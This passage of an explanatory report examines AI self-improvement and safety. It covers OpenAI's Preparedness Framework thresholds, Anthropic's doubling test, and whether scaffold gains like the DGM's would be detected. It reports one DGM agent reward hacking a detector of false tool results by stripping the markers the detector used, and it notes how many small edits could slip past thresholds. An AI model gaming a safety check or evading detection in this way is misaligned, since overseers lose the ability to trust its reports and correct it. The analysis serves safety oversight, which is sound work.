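Weston and Foerster also argue that some AI systems cause harm because they aren't capable enough. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, can work because the model fails to detect the trick. More capable AI could help researchers find and fix such weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues suggest using open-ended search to generate varied attacks on AI systems, automate research into how models work internally, and develop monitors that adapt as the systems they supervise change.

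In the DGM experiment on invented tool results, one agent somewhat reduced the false reports, but another raised its score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. This shows that self-modification has promise for improving safety, but also that agents can reward hack a safety goal.

Conitzer thinks that AI can usefully assist research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but that automating this research completely is close to a contradiction. Building the system that takes over would be people's last piece of alignment work, so they would have to get it right before handing over. He also doubts that people understand the possible outcomes well enough to do this. Self-improvement is more likely to help with safety where people can check the results independently. For example, they can test whether an attack on a model works much more easily than they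 can test a claim that a future system will remain safe.

### Developers' thresholds for self-improvement

Some AI companies have set thresholds at which self-improvement would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, and defines two such thresholds for it.

| Level | What AI must be able to do | OpenAI's response |
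|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply stronger security controls |
| Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

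OpenAI's example of the faster pace is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in four weeks. This part of the test would detect the acceleration late, because a company could develop three generations of models in the 12 weeks it spent confirming that the pace had lasted. The other part could give an earlier warning, but its term "superhuman research scientist" is open to interpretation.

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises that vagueness and calls for independent organisations to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says that in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators.

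The requirement to halt also depends on OpenAI's own judgment of which safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the first model it rated Critical in any category, in this case cybersecurity, and the stronger safeguards planned for its release. A Critical rating therefore need not lead to a lasting halt. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

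Anthropic instead tests whether the pace of AI progress has doubled and stayed at least that fast. An acceleration should reach a twofold threshold sooner than a fivefold one if both are measured from the same starting point.

OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

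### Would a threshold register a change to the scaffold?

The DGM went from 20.0% to 50.0% on its coding problems without changing its language models. A framework that tested only new models would miss such an improvement. As written, OpenAI's framework is broader, covering agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including important ones that the company uses only internally. It also requires tests with the best available scaffolds and treats the results as a lower bound, because someone may later build a better scaffold.

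A gradual improvement could escape notice. If 50 edits each raised an agent's score by 0.6 percentage points, no single edit would look like a substantial advance, but together they would add 30 points. Comparing each version with the original, as well as with its parent, would reveal the change. The company would also have to know that the agent existed. Outside researchers built the DGM using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a customer could do the same without publishing the result.

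A threshold based on the speed of AI progress would reflect a better scaffold only indirectly. If an improved agent helped researchers develop new models sooner, the measurements would eventually show the faster pace, but the pace might not change if the agent only made an existing model much better at hacking or at editing other agents. OpenAI's High threshold is more suitable because it is based on how much help researchers receive, which a better scaffold can increase. To detect such a change early, a company would need to repeat the same research tasks regularly with its best current agents, even when it had no new model to release.
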